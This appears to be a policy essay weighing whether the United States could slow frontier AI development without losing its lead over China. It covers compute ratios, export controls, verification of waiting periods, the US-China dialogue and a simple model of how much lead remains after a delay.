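- China might pool its computing when American companies cannot.
- Export controls might fail while the United States slows down.
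- The United States might lose its lead by accident.

China could remove most of the American company's advantage in research speed by pooling its computing. If the Chinese company had a third of its country's computing and China gave it the rest, the American company's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. The United States would still have nine times as much computing in total, but it would need to pool its own computing to get the full benefit in research.

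The objection about export controls is serious because the argument depends on the ratio of American to Chinese computing capacity, which policy can change. Commey notes that in January 2026 the United States began considering some exports of H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group describes American controls as at a crossroads between firm enforcement and bargaining with China, and expects something in between. The size of the American advantage is also uncertain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1.

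The United States could recover from accidentally losing its lead if Parrack's speed estimate held. A country three months behind but moving 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months. But the estimate assumes that both countries have equally capable models. If China were ahead, its better models would speed up its research, and the United States might take much longer to catch up or never do so.

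### Why the AI Futures Project wants an agreement

The AI Futures Project accepts that slowing down in the United States would help but doubts it would be enough. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland, replying for the project, says making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

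The project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

A domestic rule might still leave a lot of danger. Lifland and colleagues give an illustrative 40 percent risk of catastrophe, the figure Gan borrowed from the project, under strict American regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China. That would be much lower than 75 percent, but still not very small.

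Parrack and Lifland could both be right. Parrack asks whether the United States would still be ahead after slowing down, and Lifland asks whether the slowdown would give it enough time to make AI safe. Their answers conflict only if the computing advantage is large enough to allow the many years of delay that Lifland thinks necessary, and Parrack's figures do not show that it is. Someone who thinks alignment needs only another year has much less reason to insist on a treaty.

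### Sceptics of any slowdown

Elliot Leavy thinks even a modest slowdown would be self-sabotage (*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, 2026). Leavy sees two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or publishing the open models that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months.

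The point about open models is an argument against requiring control over every model after release. It is a weak argument against Amodei's waiting period, which would let a company publish a model's weights on the first day. The point about superintelligence still applies, since the wait would slow American research.

Some officials share Leavy's view. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". That judgement makes sense if a poorly aligned system would still mostly obey its owner. If it would not, the first country to build such a system could also be the first to lose control of it.

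Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks what a lead would consist of. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories and robots using slightly weaker models. A two-month lead on a test matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. An overwhelming American lead could also be dangerous, because China might attack before the lead became permanent.

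Others distrust the call to slow down because it comes from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. A rule that slows everyone equally could help keep Anthropic in the lead. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would be harmful.

### China may slow down when America does

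An American slowdown would shrink the American lead less if Chinese companies depend on American models. Lifland and colleagues expect it to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Some people say both that Chinese companies copy American models and that they would overtake American companies if America slowed down. The newsletter post *America First* points out that these claims are in tension. The post admits that its case is speculative, and that Chinese researchers invented several techniques that American companies now use.

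Which country a wait slows depends on whether it delays internal use or public release. Under Amodei's rule, an American company could still sell a new model immediately, and a Chinese company could start training its own model on the answers (distillation) that day. A hold on public release would deny the Chinese company those answers, but would let the American company continue its research in private. To slow both countries, a rule would have to delay internal use and public release together, or the American company would have to prevent distillation.

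### One company, one country or both countries

| Who waits | What the wait delays | What it costs those who wait | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its own model; similar abilities elsewhere only until a rival catches up | Customers and part of its lead over every rival | Evaluators working inside the company |
| All American companies | The frontier, for as long as China stays behind | Part of their lead over China, but little of their position against each other | Auditors with access to every company's staff and computing records |
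| The United States and China | The frontier in both countries | Later benefits, but little position if both comply | Inspections of chips and data centres, plus access to internal records |

It is fairly easy to check that a single company is waiting if the company cooperates. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The main weakness of a wait by one company is that it achieves little once a rival catches up.

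A national rule largely solves that problem among American companies, though it needs auditors who can detect hidden research. The remaining downside of waiting depends on what China does. In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, Hal Brands argues that a country thinking of slowing down must also make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return (AEI, 2026).

An international waiting period would be the hardest to check. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. During a 60-day wait, engineers could use a finished model on day 20 without leaving any such trace outside the building. A limit on computing would therefore be easier for rival states to verify. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that one country could use alone and others that need the other country's cooperation.

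The two governments have started to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was chosen to lead the American side of a dialogue on AI in September, and the Center for American Progress urged both sides to discuss slowing development there, though it expected no treaty. The think tank IFP wants them to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. Amodei welcomed steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, which could help after an accident but would not slow development.

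Supporters of a deal disagree about how to get one. Anthropic thinks cooperation on safety is most likely if the United States first protects its computing advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, warns that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions. A large lead may give the United States more to bargain with, but it also makes an agreement to freeze current positions less attractive to China.

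### What to measure

Better evidence on the gaps between developers could settle much of this dispute. The most useful public figure comes from AISI's July findings, which Commey cites. In tests of hacking ability, the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The importance of that gap depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying. If a share *s* of it does, a rough estimate of the lead after a slowdown is:

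remaining lead = current lead − (1 − *s*) × delay

If the followers copied nothing, Gould and Bostock's estimated delay of 126 days (4.1 months) would erase a four-month lead and cut a seven-month lead to about three months. If half of the followers' progress came from copying, the four-month lead would shrink to about two months and the seven-month lead to about five. AISI's figures cover one field and only released models, so they are a weak basis for a national decision. A government would also need to know how far ahead each company's unreleased models are.

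Nobody has a good estimate of *s*, which *America First* lists among the figures researchers should collect. Researchers could estimate it by studying periods when American companies keep a capability private. For example, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April because of its hacking ability. If Chinese models then improved more slowly at hacking than at skills that public American models already had, a likely reason would be that their developers had no public model with that hacking ability to copy. Researchers would have to allow for theft, and for the possibility that hacking is harder to learn.

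For early access, the most useful measurement is the time from a defender's first use of a model to a working repair on the defender's systems. Companies could collect it from the hospitals and banks that already have early access, and compare it with how long openly available models take to match that model's abilities. If repairs usually take five months and an equivalent open model arrives in four, a 60-day head start will leave most of those systems exposed.
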